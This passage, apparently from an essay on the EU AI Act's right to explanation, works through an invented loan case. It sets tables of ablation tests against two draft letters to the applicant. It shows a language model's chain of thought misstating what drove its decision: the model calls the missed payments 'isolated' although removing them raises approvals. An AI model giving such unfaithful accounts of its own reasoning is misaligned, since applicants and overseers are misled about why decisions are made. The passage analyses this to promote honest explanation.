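But the amendments postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. Section 1 contains the rule that classifies these systems as high-risk, and Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, so one could argue that the right has no practical effect on loans until December 2027. On the other hand, Article 86 identifies the systems it covers by referring directly to Annex III, which is already part of the Act. The amending regulation doesn't settle the question, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation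 Timeline* (2026) gives no separate date for Article 86.

Older systems may remain exempt for longer. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The GDPR already applies, so a bank that makes automated decisions about individuals can't wait for this question to be settled.

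### Two letters about the loan

Suppose the applicant is a sole trader, and the bank used the version of the prompt with a chain of thought and the branch manager's note. The auditor has repeated the main tests on this version, running each prompt 1,000 times. These results are invented too.

| Prompt | Approvals | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 86% | 1.8 |
| Without the contract argument | 57% | 0.3 |
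| With the copier contract instead | 60% | 0.4 |
| With one week left on the supply contract | 60% | 0.4 |
| Without the manager's note | 73% | 1.0 |
| Without the missed payments | 94% | 2.8 |

A poor letter might quote the model's stated reasoning:

> Our AI system carefully considered all the information in your application. It approved your loan because "the contract makes the firm's income secure, so the risk is low". It found your missed payments to be isolated, so they did not affect the decision.

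| Phrase | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| "carefully considered all the information" | Only the fact that the information was in the prompt |
| "because 'the contract makes the firm's income secure…'" | A sentence in one chain of thought. The tests show that the contract did matter, but the letter doesn't use them |
| "so the risk is low" | The model's own text. Nobody has measured the risk |
| "they did not affect the decision" | The word "isolated" in the chain of thought. The claim is false, because removing the missed payments raises approvals to 94 per cent |

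The letter also leaves out the manager's note. The applicant would probably conclude that the model approved the loan because of the contract, but with the note in the prompt, the model approves the loan 57 per cent of the time even without the contract.

A sound letter could use the test results instead:

> We gave your application to a language model, which wrote out some reasoning and then answered "approve". We followed that answer. To find out what influenced it, we ran your application many more times and changed one detail at a time. The model approved the unchanged application in 86 per cent of runs. Without your three-year supply contract, it did so in 57 per cent, and a contract with only a week left made almost no difference. Your missed payments counted against you, but less than the contract counted for you. Your file also contained a note that the branch manager favoured approval,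 and without it the model approved in 73 per cent of runs. These results apply only to your application and the version of the model we used. We have not established what happened inside the model.

| Phrase | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| "We followed that answer" | The bank's records of its own procedure |
| "Without your three-year supply contract… 57 per cent" | Removing the argument. The copier contract gives only 60 per cent, so most of the effect comes from the content |
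| "a contract with only a week left made almost no difference" | A test of the contract's strength, with 60 per cent approvals against 57 with no contract |
| "by less than the contract counted in your favour" | Differences in log-odds of 1.0 for the missed payments and 1.5 for the contract |
| "Without the note… 73 per cent" | Removing the note and leaving everything else in place |
| "the version of the model we used" | Running every test on that version |
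| "We have not established what happened inside the model" | The lack of any patching experiment on this version of the prompt |

The sound letter is longer, and some applicants would prefer one without percentages. The bank could write that the contract "made approval much more likely" and keep the figures on file, but it should still mention the note. If the bank is embarrassed to tell applicants that the manager's opinion influenced the model, it should remove the note and decide again. The model would then approve 73 per cent of the time with the contract and 38 per cent without it, and the bank could truthfully write that the model would probably have refused the loan without the contract.

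A refusal would be harder to explain. The model refuses the unchanged application in 14 per cent of runs, and the bank might have acted on one of them. "We refused your loan because of your missed payments" would be partly true, since refusals fall to 6 per cent without the missed payments. But the model could have approved the same application on another run, and the bank would have to admit that in an honest letter. The bank can largely avoid this problem by running each application many times and following the majority, which here would mean approving the loan.
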